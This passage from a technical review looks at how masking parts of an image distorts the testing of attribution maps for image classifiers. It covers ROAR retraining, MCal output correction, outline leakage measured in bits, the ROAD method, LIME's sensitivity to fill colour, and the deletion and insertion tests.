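1. Compute an attribution map for every image in the training and test sets.
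2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels, say 30%, with a constant value.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the modified training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the modified test images.
5. Repeat for other shares and other attribution methods, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen pixels.

Jain and colleagues took the idea of retraining from ROAR, but they hid random patches, so one retrained network could serve for many tests. ROAR removes pixels according to an attribution map, so each attribution method and each share of pixels removed needs its own training runs.

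Hooker and colleagues found that many popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which each combine several maps, did better. The finding shows how misleading a test without retraining can be, because deleting pixels from an image can lower an ordinary network's accuracy even when the ranking used to choose them is worthless.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* supports the same point with an artificial dataset whose informative features are known. When the ranking put those features last, accuracy after retraining stayed level until 75% of all features had been removed and the informative ones began to be removed too. A drop in accuracy under ROAR is therefore good evidence that the deleted pixels contained useful information.

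Unchanged accuracy after retraining is weaker evidence than a drop. Hooker and colleagues note that if several features contain the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports an extreme case on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. For three attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, accuracy after retraining did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. The remaining 30% were enough for a newly trained network, but the original network may still have used many of the deleted pixels.

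ROAR thus measures what a network can learn from the remaining pixels rather than what the original network used. One of the paper's NeurIPS 2019 reviewers noted that ROAR defines importance by what a classifier can do with the information. That definition is reasonable for comparing maps across a dataset, but it doesn't explain why a particular network classified a particular photograph as a dog.

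The computing time also limits its use. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) describes a study of eight attribution methods, with five shares of deleted pixels per method and three runs per share, for a total of 120 training runs. The researchers used CIFAR-10 because that many runs on ImageNet were infeasible. At the 20 hours Jain and colleagues needed to train each ResNet-50, the runs would have taken 100 days on the same four processors. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination to average out differences between training runs.

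Later work found that the shape of the deleted area affects the result. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in favour of blurry attribution maps. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, two methods with smooth maps did slightly better than a method with detailed ones, and smoothing the detailed maps made them do nearly as well.

A likely reason is that a blurry map deletes one large area, while a detailed map deletes scattered pixels. A retrained network can learn to infer a missing pixel from its visible neighbours, so scattered deletions remove little information. Scattered patches are the most harmful to an ordinary ResNet-50, but retraining may make them the least harmful. Both rankings therefore depend on more than the importance of the deleted content.

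### Correcting only the output scores

Sridhar and colleagues presented a much cheaper remedy at the ICLR conference in 2026. Their method, MCal, leaves both the fill and the network as they are and corrects the class scores afterwards. If z is the list of m class scores for a masked image, the corrected scores are

R(z) = Wz + b,

where W is an m×m grid of numbers and b a list of m numbers. This is an affine correction: each new score is a weighted sum of all the old ones plus a constant. If a network leans towards "healthy" whenever parts of a scan are black, the correction can lower that score and raise others.

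To fit W and b, Sridhar and colleagues take pairs of an intact image x and a masked version x′, and minimise the average of

CrossEntropy[R(f(x′)), Class(f(x))].

Here f(x′) is the network's list of scores for the masked image, and Class(f(x)) is the class it predicted for the intact one. The cross-entropy is small when the corrected scores give that class a high probability. Fitting the correction is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck in a false minimum. For brain scans with four classes, the correction has 20 adjustable numbers and takes seconds to fit. Because the bias grows as more of the image is hidden, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each hidden fraction.

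MCal was tested on three collections of medical images: brain scans, chest X-rays (CheXpert) and microscope images of breast tissue (BreakHis). The classifier was ViT-B16, a vision transformer, and the fill was black. The table gives the missingness bias, measured here by comparing how often the network predicts each class on masked and intact images. Zero means the frequencies are the same.

| Remedy | Brain scans | Chest X-rays | Breast tissue |
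|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| Mean colour instead of black | 0.151 | 0.097 | 0.420 |
| Attention masking | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| Retraining with half of the patches hidden | 0.0007 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| MCal | 0.0074 | 0.0088 | 0.0043 |

MCal reduced the bias more than retraining did on two of the three collections, but retraining was clearly better on the brain scans. The comparison somewhat favours MCal, because MCal used a separate correction for each share of the image hidden, while retraining produced one network for all shares. When Sridhar and colleagues used a single MCal correction for all shares, MCal typically did worse than retraining.

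The poor result for attention masking is surprising because this technique makes the transformer ignore the hidden patches, much like token dropping, which worked well on ImageNet. The measure may explain part of the difference. When a mask hides a tumour, "no tumour" becomes a reasonable answer, so the class frequencies should change. The measure counts that change as bias, along with the errors that black patches cause.

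The same problem affects MCal's objective. The correction learns to reproduce the prediction for the intact image, even where the mask has removed the evidence for it. Its only input is the list of scores for the masked image, from which it learns which class the network usually predicts for the complete image. Generative fills address a similar question. The correction can't recover a hidden tumour, and in a test of whether the network needs the tumour region, it can hide part of the effect by pulling the prediction back towards the original.

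Some of the effect of hiding a particular region survives the correction. For two masks that hide the same share of the image, the constants cancel, and the corrected scores differ by W(z₁ − z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are the original scores. If the original scores change with the hidden region, the corrected scores will normally change too. However, W mixes the classes, so a change in the corrected score for "tumour" may come partly from a change in the original score for "healthy".

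Sridhar and colleagues did not test MCal on convolutional networks. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, W and b would also contain 1,001,000 numbers, too many to determine reliably from a small set of image pairs. For such cases, they suggest penalising large values or adjusting each class score separately, which needs only 2,000 numbers. But a standard calibration method that also adjusts each score separately did little to reduce the bias in their experiment. The bias was 0.127, 0.202 and 0.166 on the three collections, worse than with no remedy on two of them.

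When a ResNet-50 classifies photographs heavily masked with scattered black patches, an affine correction could lower the scores for "maze" and "crossword puzzle" in all of them. The right class would then rank first only if evidence for it had reached the output scores and those two classes had outranked it. If the patches had already disrupted the features in earlier layers, correcting the scores could not restore the lost evidence. Before fitting a correction, researchers could easily check which case applies by recording how often the right class still ranks among the top few.

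## When the outline of the mask gives the class away

If an experimenter blacks out a pair of sunglasses exactly along the rims, the face has a black patch in the shape of sunglasses. None of the sunglasses' original pixels are left, but a person would still recognize the shape, and a network might too. This is outline leakage, where the shape or position of the mask gives the network information about the class.

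The outline of a mask can leak the class if the mask follows an object or comes from an attribution map, but not if it is made of random patches.

### Measuring the leak in bits

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out how this leak distorts tests that rank attribution maps by deleting pixels. In tests like ROAR, a network retrained on the damaged pictures learns anything in them that predicts the class, including the pattern of deleted pixels.

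The analysis uses mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

I(X; C) = H(C) − H(C | X).

H(C) is the uncertainty about the class C before one sees X, and H(C | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. With two equally likely classes, H(C) is 1 bit. If M is the mask and x̃ the masked image, then

I(x̃; C) = I(C; x̃ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x̃).

Rong and colleagues call the left side the evaluation outcome. It is the class information in the masked image, and it limits the accuracy any classifier can reach. On the right, the feature information, I(C; x̃ | M), is what the masked image adds for someone who already knows the mask. The test is meant to measure this term. The mask information, I(C; M), is what the mask reveals about the class on its own. The last term, I(C; M | x̃), is the mitigator, which is what the mask would still add for someone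 who has already seen the masked image. When the fill conceals the mask well, the mitigator is large and cancels the mask information.

The equation holds for any mask and any fill. Moving the mitigator to the left side makes each side equal to the information that the image and mask together give about the class. The two sides differ only in whether they count the image or the mask first.

For two equally likely classes, Rong and colleagues give bounds that turn bits into accuracy. If I is the evaluation outcome, the best possible accuracy A satisfies

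(1 + I) / 2 ≤ A ≤ H₂⁻¹(1 − I),

where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), and H₂⁻¹ returns the p between ½ and 1. Zero bits allow only 50%, which is guessing, and one bit allows 100%. Half a bit allows something between 75% and 89%.

Their example is a task with two classes, "object on the left" and "object on the right". A good attribution map marks the object, so the experimenter deletes pixels on the side where the object was. If the two classes are equally common and the background contains no hint of the side, the mask alone reveals the class and so carries one full bit of information about it. The result of the test then depends entirely on how visible the fill is.

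| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 100% |
| Partly recognisable | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 bits | 75% to 89% |
| Indistinguishable from the background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 50% |

A retrained network can classify every picture correctly from the outline of the grey fill, even when the fill completely covers the object. Accuracy then doesn't fall even though the map found all the important pixels, so the map appears to have missed them.

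The two ends of the range in the middle row correspond to different kinds of imperfect fill. If the fill is plainly visible in half of the pictures and undetectable in the rest, the network gets the first half right and guesses on the others, for an accuracy of 75%. If every picture contains the same faint hint, accuracy can reach 89%.

When the experimenter deletes the least important pixels first, high accuracy counts as success, so a mask outline that reveals the class raises the map's score. Rong and colleagues describe a worthless map that leads to pixels being deleted from the top of the picture for one class and from the bottom for the other. A retrained network can tell the classes apart by where the pixels are missing, so the map gets the best possible score.

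In the left-or-right task, the decomposition gives zero feature information whatever the visible pixels contain. Suppose the object casts a shadow that stays in view and also identifies the side. Someone who knows the mask learns nothing from the shadow, so the feature information is still zero. The mitigator is zero as well, because the picture already determines the class. A high outcome with a zero mitigator can therefore mean that the network has found the mask or that it has found the shadow. Telling which requires a separate check of whether the mask can be recovered from the picture.

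### How much a mask reveals on real images

Rong and colleagues made this check on CIFAR-10. They call a fill invertible if both the mask and the visible pixels can be recovered from the masked image, which is the case when the fill is a colour that never occurs in the photographs. The mitigator is zero for an invertible fill. A constant grey fill comes very close to being invertible. A small network of three convolutional layers, trained to label each pixel as original or filled, made almost no mistakes on images with the grey fill.

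They then trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, which were black-and-white patterns containing no pixel values from the photographs. The masks came from eight attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and three variants of each that combine several maps. With masks from the SmoothGrad variant of Integrated Gradients, the network identified the class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% on the complete photographs.

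Part of the reason may be that these maps mark scattered pixels along contours, so the mask roughly outlines the object. The maps also come from a trained network and can contain traces of its prediction. Either way, a test that fills such masks with grey and retrains measures the information in the mask's shape as well as in the remaining pixels.

The accuracies after retraining fit this account. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for one of the SmoothGrad variants, with the most important pixels deleted first.

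| Share of pixels deleted | Grey, retrained | Noisy linear fill, retrained | Grey, not retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.9 | 69.7 | 44.1 |
| 30% | 75.6 | 67.3 | 22.0 |
| 50% | 75.0 | 67.5 | 14.7 |
| 90% | 65.2 | 60.4 | 10.9 |

With the grey fill, accuracy stays near 75% as the share of deleted pixels rises from 10% to 50%. Both fills leave the same pixels visible, so the gap of 5 to 8 points between the retrained columns must come from the fill, most likely because the network can read the mask's outline. Even with the less conspicuous fill, the network is right 60% of the time when 90% of the pixels are deleted. Either the remaining 10% contain a lot of evidence, or the network can still partly recognise the mask.

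### Noisy linear imputation and ROAD

The ideal fill for this purpose is what Rong and colleagues call minimally revealing. The masked image should carry almost no information about the mask, I(x̃; M) ≈ 0, and for pictures of the same class the two should be independent. The mutual information usually cannot be exactly zero, because if image and mask both depend on the class, they share at least that information.

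Noisy linear imputation is their practical approximation. It assumes that each hidden pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one:

x_ij = (1/6) · (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12) · (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours).

Each hidden pixel contributes one such equation, in which visible neighbours have known values and hidden neighbours are unknowns. A standard solver finds all the unknowns together. The method then adds a little random noise (standard deviation 0.1), because a network could otherwise learn to detect pixels that fit the equation exactly.

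Consider a row with a visible 8, four hidden cells and a visible 2. If each hidden cell must equal the average of its left and right neighbours, the hidden values are 6.8, 5.6, 4.4 and 3.2, which fall evenly from 8 to 2. Neighbour padding instead gives 8, 8, 2 and 2, with a jump in the middle.

The small pixel-labelling network made many more mistakes on the linear fill than on grey. A generative model came closer still to the ideal, but it added false patterns to a dog's coat and produced artefacts when most of the picture was missing. Rong and colleagues prefer the linear fill for these reasons and because it needs little computation.

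They call the complete procedure ROAD, for "remove and debias". It deletes pixels in the order given by the attribution map, fills them with noisy linear imputation, and tests the original network without retraining. To judge ROAD, they ranked the eight attribution methods twice, first deleting the most important pixels first, then deleting the least important first. They compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

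| Rankings compared | Constant fill | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, both retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, neither retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retrained and not retrained, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained and not retrained, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The rank of the SmoothGrad variant of Integrated Gradients, whose masks were easy to classify, depended on the removal order, as expected if the masks leaked the class. With a constant fill, it ranked last among the four versions of Integrated Gradients when the most important pixels were removed first, and first when the least important were removed first. With the linear fill, it ranked first in both orders. The linear fill also makes retraining nearly irrelevant to the ranking, so retraining can be skipped and an evaluation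 takes 33 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

Rong and colleagues suggest that the leak may explain much of the earlier inconsistency, which is plausible for the retrained networks. But agreement between the two orders rose by almost as much without retraining, and a network that has never trained on masked images can't have learned what a pattern of grey pixels means. Much of that gain may come from a fill that disrupts the network less. Agreement between two rankings also doesn't show that either is correct.

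The result is weaker on larger photographs. On Food-101, a set of food pictures, the linear fill improved agreement between the two orders after retraining but slightly reduced it without retraining, the setting recommended in ROAD. The attribution methods' accuracy curves were often very close together there, so small differences can change their ranking.

The linear fill will also probably work less well when the mask is a whole object. In CIFAR-10 images, adjacent pixels have a correlation of 0.89, so averaging reconstructs a lone missing pixel well. In the middle of a gap a hundred pixels wide, the same equations give a smooth patch without texture, which still has the object's outline when the background is a lawn or a brick wall.

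### The exact mask against the same mask in pieces

Mutual information measures how much a classifier could learn from the mask, but a network trained without masks may use little of that information. Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore tested how much an ordinary ResNet-50 gains from an object's outline.

They started with photographs that the network classified correctly and used object outlines from the Pixel ImageNet collection to mask exactly the relevant object. Then they cut the mask into four quarters of 112×112 pixels and moved each quarter to the diagonally opposite corner. The rearranged mask hides as many pixels as the original but no longer has a recognizable shape. They measured accuracy with both masks for blackout, greyout and layer masking.

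They reason that an outline helps the network only when the mask is whole. If it helps a lot, accuracy with the exact mask will be close to accuracy with the broken mask. A large difference (broken minus exact) should therefore mean the network makes little use of the outline.

Layer masking had the lowest average accuracy of the three methods with the exact mask and the highest with the broken one, so its difference was the largest. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that it depends least on the shape of the mask.

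This pattern is stronger for some classes than for others. For sunglasses and obelisks, which have distinctive shapes, the difference was much smaller with black and grey fills than with layer masking. Colour adds to the effect, since many sunglasses are black and most obelisks are grey. For T-shirts, the difference could even be negative, meaning that the network did better with the shirt exactly covered than with the pieces elsewhere. An experimenter who saw only the results for the exact mask would conclude that the network recognises T-shirts from their surroundings, when some of the evidence came from the shirt-shaped patch.

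Some birds showed the opposite pattern. With the prairie grouse blacked out, the network often classified the image as "black grouse", and it classified masked bee eaters as kites or vultures. Accuracy with the exact mask was therefore very low, and the difference was large. The experimenter would underestimate how much information the network gets from the surroundings, because the black bird-shaped patch outweighs it.

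"Black grouse" is a sensible answer only for something black and shaped like a grouse, so the network probably used the outline but chose the wrong species. The test counts this as independence from the outline, because a large difference is supposed to mean that the outline matters little. This kind of leak shows up in a list of the wrong answers but not in accuracy on the correct class.

### What moving the pieces uncovers

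The comparison has a larger problem. Moving the mask away from the object brings the object back into view.

Swapping the quarters of the mask shifts it by half the picture horizontally and vertically, and anything that leaves the frame re-enters on the other side. Any object that spans at most half the width or half the height of the picture is therefore completely uncovered. A square object 160 pixels wide is 64% visible, and one 200 pixels wide is still 23% visible. Accuracy with the broken mask is thus largely accuracy on a visible object with patches of fill elsewhere in the picture.

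Balasubramanian and Feizi argue that the lost content is the same for all three methods and so cancels when they are compared. The same pixels become visible again with each method, but how well the network can use them depends on the method. On random patches, black and grey fills interfered with visible content far more than layer masking did. A method that interferes less will score higher with the broken mask even if outlines have no effect, and this alone would give layer masking a larger difference.

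The reversal between the two masks is better evidence than the size of the difference. If layer masking merely disturbed the network less, it should have had the highest accuracy with both masks, but it had the lowest when the mask exactly covered the object. Black and grey fills therefore gave the network something that helped it identify the hidden object, most likely the outline, often with a matching colour.

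A competing explanation is that layer masking extends the surroundings into the gap, and a lawn that continues where the bird was may count as evidence against a bird, while a grey patch is neutral. Inaccurate outlines would work against the observed result, because if a rim of the object stays visible, layer masking spreads it into the gap, which should raise the method's accuracy with the exact mask.

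A cleaner control would use photographs that contain no sunglasses, so that the hidden pixels are irrelevant to the class. It would test whether a sunglasses mask raises the "sunglasses" score more than a mask of equal area from another class does on the same photographs.

### The same test after training with grey

For a ResNet-50 that had seen grey areas in training, however, black and grey reached average accuracies comparable to layer masking or higher. Layer masking still had a slightly larger average difference between the broken and the exact mask. For sunglasses and megaliths, the difference remained smaller with black and grey, so the outline probably still helped. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that more training doesn't fix sensitivity to shape as easily as sensitivity to colour. This is plausible, since a network can learn to handle grey without being trained on grey areas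 shaped like a megalith.

Crates and pizzas fill most of the picture, and their outlines give little information about the class. All the methods had low accuracy with the exact mask. With the broken mask, when parts of the object reappeared, greyout did best because the network was already used to grey. Layer masking has no advantage in such cases.

The study's preprint, *Towards Better Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), also tests other architectures. WideResNet-50, AlexNet, SqueezeNet and DenseNet, all trained without grey, behaved much like the ordinary ResNet-50. For EfficientNet and MobileNet-v3, both trained with grey, layer masking remained useful for megaliths and hammerhead sharks but not for pizza or carbonara.

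### Can these networks recognise an outline?

Outline leakage requires a network that responds to shape, and for several years the common view was that convolutional networks mostly don't. That view goes back to an experiment that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2019. They made images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair, and had people and networks classify them. People's answers tended to match the shape, while the networks' answers tended to match the texture. A flat patch should have little effect on a network that relies on texture, whatever the patch's outline.

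Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the design of that experiment. The texture images also contained colours and pieces of contour from the second object. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave a network far more of it to respond to. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

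In their own test, they weakened one kind of information at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 broad categories and showed them to 20 people for a fifth of a second each. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3×3 grid of tiles and shuffled them. To break up the parts as well, they used a 6×6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide. They reduced the texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed the colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each viewer's accuracy on the intact pictures.

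| | 3×3 tiles shuffled | 6×6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| MobileNet-v3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |

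The basic ResNet-50 lost little accuracy when large tiles were shuffled, but almost three quarters of it when the tiles were small. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape (the contours of parts) and that better training reduces this reliance considerably.

The comparison with texture isn't quite fair, because the treatments differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6×6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have done more damage. Shuffling also creates artificial edges, totalling 2,240 pixels for the 6×6 grid and 896 for the 3×3 grid. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts may affect a network by themselves, a problem that masking shares.

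A network can benefit from a silhouette without taking in all of it, because an exact mask reproduces local contours, such as the curve of a lens or the point of an obelisk, at full contrast. The shuffling test, however, measures only reliance on contours in complete photographs, not the ability to recognise an object from an empty outline. The misclassified grouse is more direct evidence that a trained network can respond to a filled outline, though it doesn't show how often this happens.

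The outline of a mask may matter less in medical, aerial and satellite images. In further tests with a ResNet-50, Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. The colour of the fill could easily matter more in medical images.

### Larger masks and rectangles

Two terms in the decomposition can be changed to reduce outline leakage. A fill that blends in raises the mitigator, and a mask that doesn't follow the object lowers the mask information. The simplest such mask is a rectangle around the object or one with a generous margin on every side.

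A rectangular mask also hides things that were meant to stay visible. A rectangle around the sunglasses covers the bridge of the nose, and one around the dog's owner covers much of the dog in their arms. If the score then falls, the experimenter can't tell whether hiding the intended object or hiding its surroundings caused the drop. Balasubramanian and Feizi consider this harmless in many pictures, but not where two important objects are close together.

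How much extra area a square mask hides depends on the object's shape. A round object fills 79% of the square around it, so the square hides about a quarter more than necessary. A stick 200 pixels long and 10 wide, lying diagonally, needs a square about 148 pixels on a side, which has eleven times the stick's area. Adding a ten-pixel margin to each side of a 60-pixel square increases the hidden area by 78%.

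Hiding the margin alone in a separate run and subtracting its effect doesn't properly correct for the margin, because that run measures it under different conditions. A mask over the margin alone has the object's outline as its inner edge and leaves the object in full view.

A rectangle doesn't remove all the information about the class either. A tall, narrow one is more likely to cover an obelisk than a pizza, and in the left-or-right task a rectangle on the correct side still reveals the class. Balasubramanian and Feizi add that the rectangle may resemble a class, such as "crate". The mask reveals nothing about the class only if its size, proportions and position are all independent of it. A fixed-size square moved through every position in every picture meets this condition, but it can't remove one whole object and leave everything else in view.

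## How the choice of masking changes an explanation

An attribution map combines the results of many masked runs, so a fill that shifts the score in every run can change which regions appear important. One can trace this effect step by step in LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations).

### How LIME turns masked images into weights

1. Divide the image into segments, such as square patches or SLIC segments.
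2. Make many copies of the image and hide a random selection of segments in each. Let z_ij be 1 if segment i is visible in copy j and 0 if it is hidden.
3. Run the network on every copy and record s_j, the score for the class in question.
4. Find the constant b and the weights w_i for which b + Σ w_i z_ij comes closest to s_j across all the copies.
5. Read each weight as the importance of its segment. A positive weight means that the score tends to be higher when the segment is visible.

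Jain and colleagues used 1,000 copies per image and fitted the raw score of the class the network predicted for the intact image. They used ridge regression, which penalises large weights to keep the fit stable. With 196 patches, 1,000 copies give only about five measurements per weight.

Suppose a photograph has three segments: a dog (10% of the area), its owner (30%) and a wall (60%). The intact image has a "dog" score of 10, and the dog contributes 4 of those points, the owner 2 and the wall none. The fill looks like part of a maze, and the "dog" score drops by one point for every tenth of the image the fill covers.

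| Visible segments | "Dog" score after a clean removal | "Dog" score with the maze-like fill |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, owner, wall | 10 | 10 |
| Dog, owner | 10 | 4 |
| Dog, wall | 8 | 5 |
| Owner, wall | 6 | 5 |
| Dog | 8 | −1 |
| Owner | 6 | −1 |
| Wall | 4 | 0 |
| None | 4 | −6 |

If every combination occurs equally often and the fit has no penalty, a segment's weight is the average score with the segment visible minus the average score with it hidden. Clean removal gives the correct weights of 4 for the dog, 2 for the owner and 0 for the wall. The maze-like fill changes these to 5, 5 and 6. The wall ranks first because hiding it adds the most fill.

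With segments of equal size, this fill would add the same amount to every weight and leave the ranking intact. But with a real fill, the first few filled patches can cause most of the drop in score. If filling even one segment reduced the score to 0, only the intact image would score 10, and all three weights would be 2.5. With 196 patches and about half of them hidden, none of the copies is close to the intact image. If the network classifies all of them as mazes, their scores depend little on which patches are visible, and LIME fits its weights to the remaining variation.

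The explanation also depends on whether LIME fits probabilities or raw scores. Probabilities add up to 1 across the classes, so a higher score for "maze" is enough to lower the probability of "dog". The raw "dog" score that Jain and colleagues fitted falls only if the fill also disrupts the features that support "dog".

### Eight colours and 28 comparisons

Jain and colleagues tested how much LIME's results depend on the fill by running it on 10,000 photographs with each of eight colours: black, white, and the six others made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the two lists of the k patches with the highest weights by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either.

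For a ResNet-50, the lists agreed barely more than random explanations would. Two random choices of 20 patches from 196 share about two patches, a similarity of roughly 0.05. Some of the disagreement may come from LIME's random sampling, which could be checked by running it twice with the same colour. The colours are also extreme, and they don't include the mean grey that many experimenters would choose. But black and white are common choices, and an explanation that changes with them is of little use. The lists for the vision transformer ViT-S were identical across colours, but only because its masked tokens were dropped, which involves no colour.

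Filling each segment with its own average colour avoids an arbitrary choice of colour but leaves some of the image's content visible. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares this fill with six fixed colours and with a random colour for each segment, measuring how much the probability of the original class changes as more segments are filled. The probability changed less with the segments' own averages than with any single colour, and the gap widened with more, smaller segments. Small segments are nearly uniform in colour, so their averages form a coarse mosaic of the original photograph. Part of the gap may also arise because this mosaic disrupts the network less than bright red does.

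Jain and colleagues then checked whether LIME's explanations identified patches that mattered. They used the top-k ablation test, hiding the k patches with the highest weights and recording how often the prediction changed. They tried four explanations on each network: its own, one from a network with the same architecture but a different random start, one from the other architecture, and a random one.

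On the ResNet-50, all four sets of explanations changed the predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, its own explanations changed them fastest, followed by those of its twin, while the ResNet-50's explanations and the random ones had little effect. LIME and the ablation test both used black patches on the ResNet-50, so the similar rates there could mean that the explanations were poor, that the test was unable to separate good explanations from bad ones, or both. After the ResNet-50 was trained with half of the patches hidden, its own explanations changed its predictions faster than the other three did. But that training helped both LIME and the test, so this comparison doesn't show whether the explanations or the test had been at fault.

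The problem extends beyond LIME. Jain and colleagues also tried a method that uses gradient descent to find a small mask that lowers the class score as much as possible. On the ResNet-50, these learned masks did no better than random ones in the same test. Such a search can probably lower the score by finding a disruptive arrangement of black patches, regardless of what they cover.

### LIME with layer masking

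Balasubramanian and Feizi used LIME with the same ResNet-50 throughout and changed only how LIME hides the segments. They used 512 photographs for which the correct class was among the network's top three predictions. The first three numeric columns give accuracy after removing the 20 segments with the highest weights, where lower is better. The remaining columns give alignment with the object, where higher is better.

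| Masking in LIME | Accuracy: 16×16 patches | Accuracy: SLIC | Accuracy: Quickshift | Alignment: 16×16 patches | Alignment: SLIC | Alignment: Quickshift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout | 0.701 | 0.740 | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.092 | 0.138 |
| Greyout | 0.609 | 0.574 | 0.348 | 0.078 | 0.171 | 0.231 |
| Layer masking | 0.334 | 0.406 | 0.229 | 0.250 | 0.280 | 0.324 |

The square patches give the fairest comparison of accuracy, because 20 patches always cover about a tenth of the picture. With SLIC and especially Quickshift, one explanation may remove more area than another only because its segments are larger.

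The removal test fills the segments with grey. This should favour the greyout explanations, since LIME fitted them to the network's outputs on images with segments greyed out, yet the layer-masking explanations did much better. The arrangement of the patches probably also put layer masking at a disadvantage, because its top patches are more likely to lie together on the object, and scattered patches disrupt a ResNet-50 more than a compact group does. The results include no row for randomly chosen segments, so it is unclear whether the blackout explanations were better than chance.

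The alignment score comes closer to answering that question. Balasubramanian and Feizi represent the object's outline as a grid of ones and zeros, subtract the grid's average from each value, and add up the results within each segment. Alignment is the cosine similarity between these sums and LIME's weights, so 1 means they are proportional. Because the sums total zero over the picture, weights unrelated to the object would score zero on average. Blackout scores 0.020, barely above that.

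Judging an explanation by alignment means assuming that the network should use the object, so an accurate explanation of a network that recognises huskies by the snow would score badly. The removal test doesn't depend on this assumption, so the agreement between the two measures is more convincing than the alignment score alone. Even with layer masking, alignment on patches is only 0.250, possibly because the network relies on a small part of the object or on its surroundings, or because LIME's weights are still noisy.

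In one photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tabby cat, LIME with black or grey fill marked parts of the cat as evidence for the dog and parts of the dog as evidence against it. Layer masking gave a map much closer to what a person would expect. Jain and colleagues caution that matching intuition doesn't guarantee that the map is accurate, because the network may use cues that people wouldn't.

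### The deletion and insertion tests

Researchers who propose a new attribution method usually compare it with older ones in two tests that track the class score. In the deletion test, they start with the complete image and replace the most important pixels first. In the insertion test, they start with an image that consists entirely of fill and restore the most important pixels first. If u₁, u₂, …, u_d are the pixels from most to least important, the two scores are

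Deletion = (1/d) Σ f(image with u₁ to u_i replaced by fill),
Insertion = (1/d) Σ f(image with only u₁ to u_i visible),

with both sums running from i = 1 to d. These are the areas under the two curves. A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

If the insertion and deletion tests use the same fill, restoring the i most important pixels produces the same image as deleting all the others, so insertion is equivalent to deletion with the least important pixels first. Usually, however, the fills differ. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) follows the common convention of using zero for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. Insertion then starts from a blurred image that the network may already partly recognise.

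Sarpong and Commey see it as an advantage that the tests don't need people to annotate the right answer. But the score can also fall steeply for reasons other than well-chosen pixels. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes pixel flipping, an older form of the deletion test, and applies it to VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Removing the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients lowered the score fastest at first, but the decline then stagnated. The review connects this with adversarial examples, images in which small, unnatural changes mislead the network.

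Ties can also affect the result. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) reports maps in which 6% to 50% of the pixels are exactly zero, because the method had set all negative values to zero. Once the test has deleted the other pixels, the order in which it deletes these depends on how the program breaks ties.

### Two pixels and three fills

Picard and colleagues show that the best map depends on the fill even for a linear model, f(x) = x·w + b. Suppose two pixels have values 1 and 2, weights 3 and 2, and b = 0, so the score is 3 + 4 = 7. A Saliency map shows the gradient, which here is the weights (3 and 2), so the first pixel ranks higher. A Gradient-Input map multiplies each weight by its pixel value (giving 3 and 4), so the second pixel ranks higher.

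The table gives the score after deleting one pixel and then both. Zero is the mean grey and −2 is roughly black, as in a normalised image. In the last row, the fill adds to each deleted pixel noise that averages −½, and the scores are averages.

| Fill | First pixel, then both | Second pixel, then both | Order with the lower deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4, 0 | 3, 0 | Second pixel first |
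| Black (−2) | −2, −10 | −1, −10 | First pixel first |
| Added noise | 5.5, 4.5 | 6, 4.5 | First pixel first |

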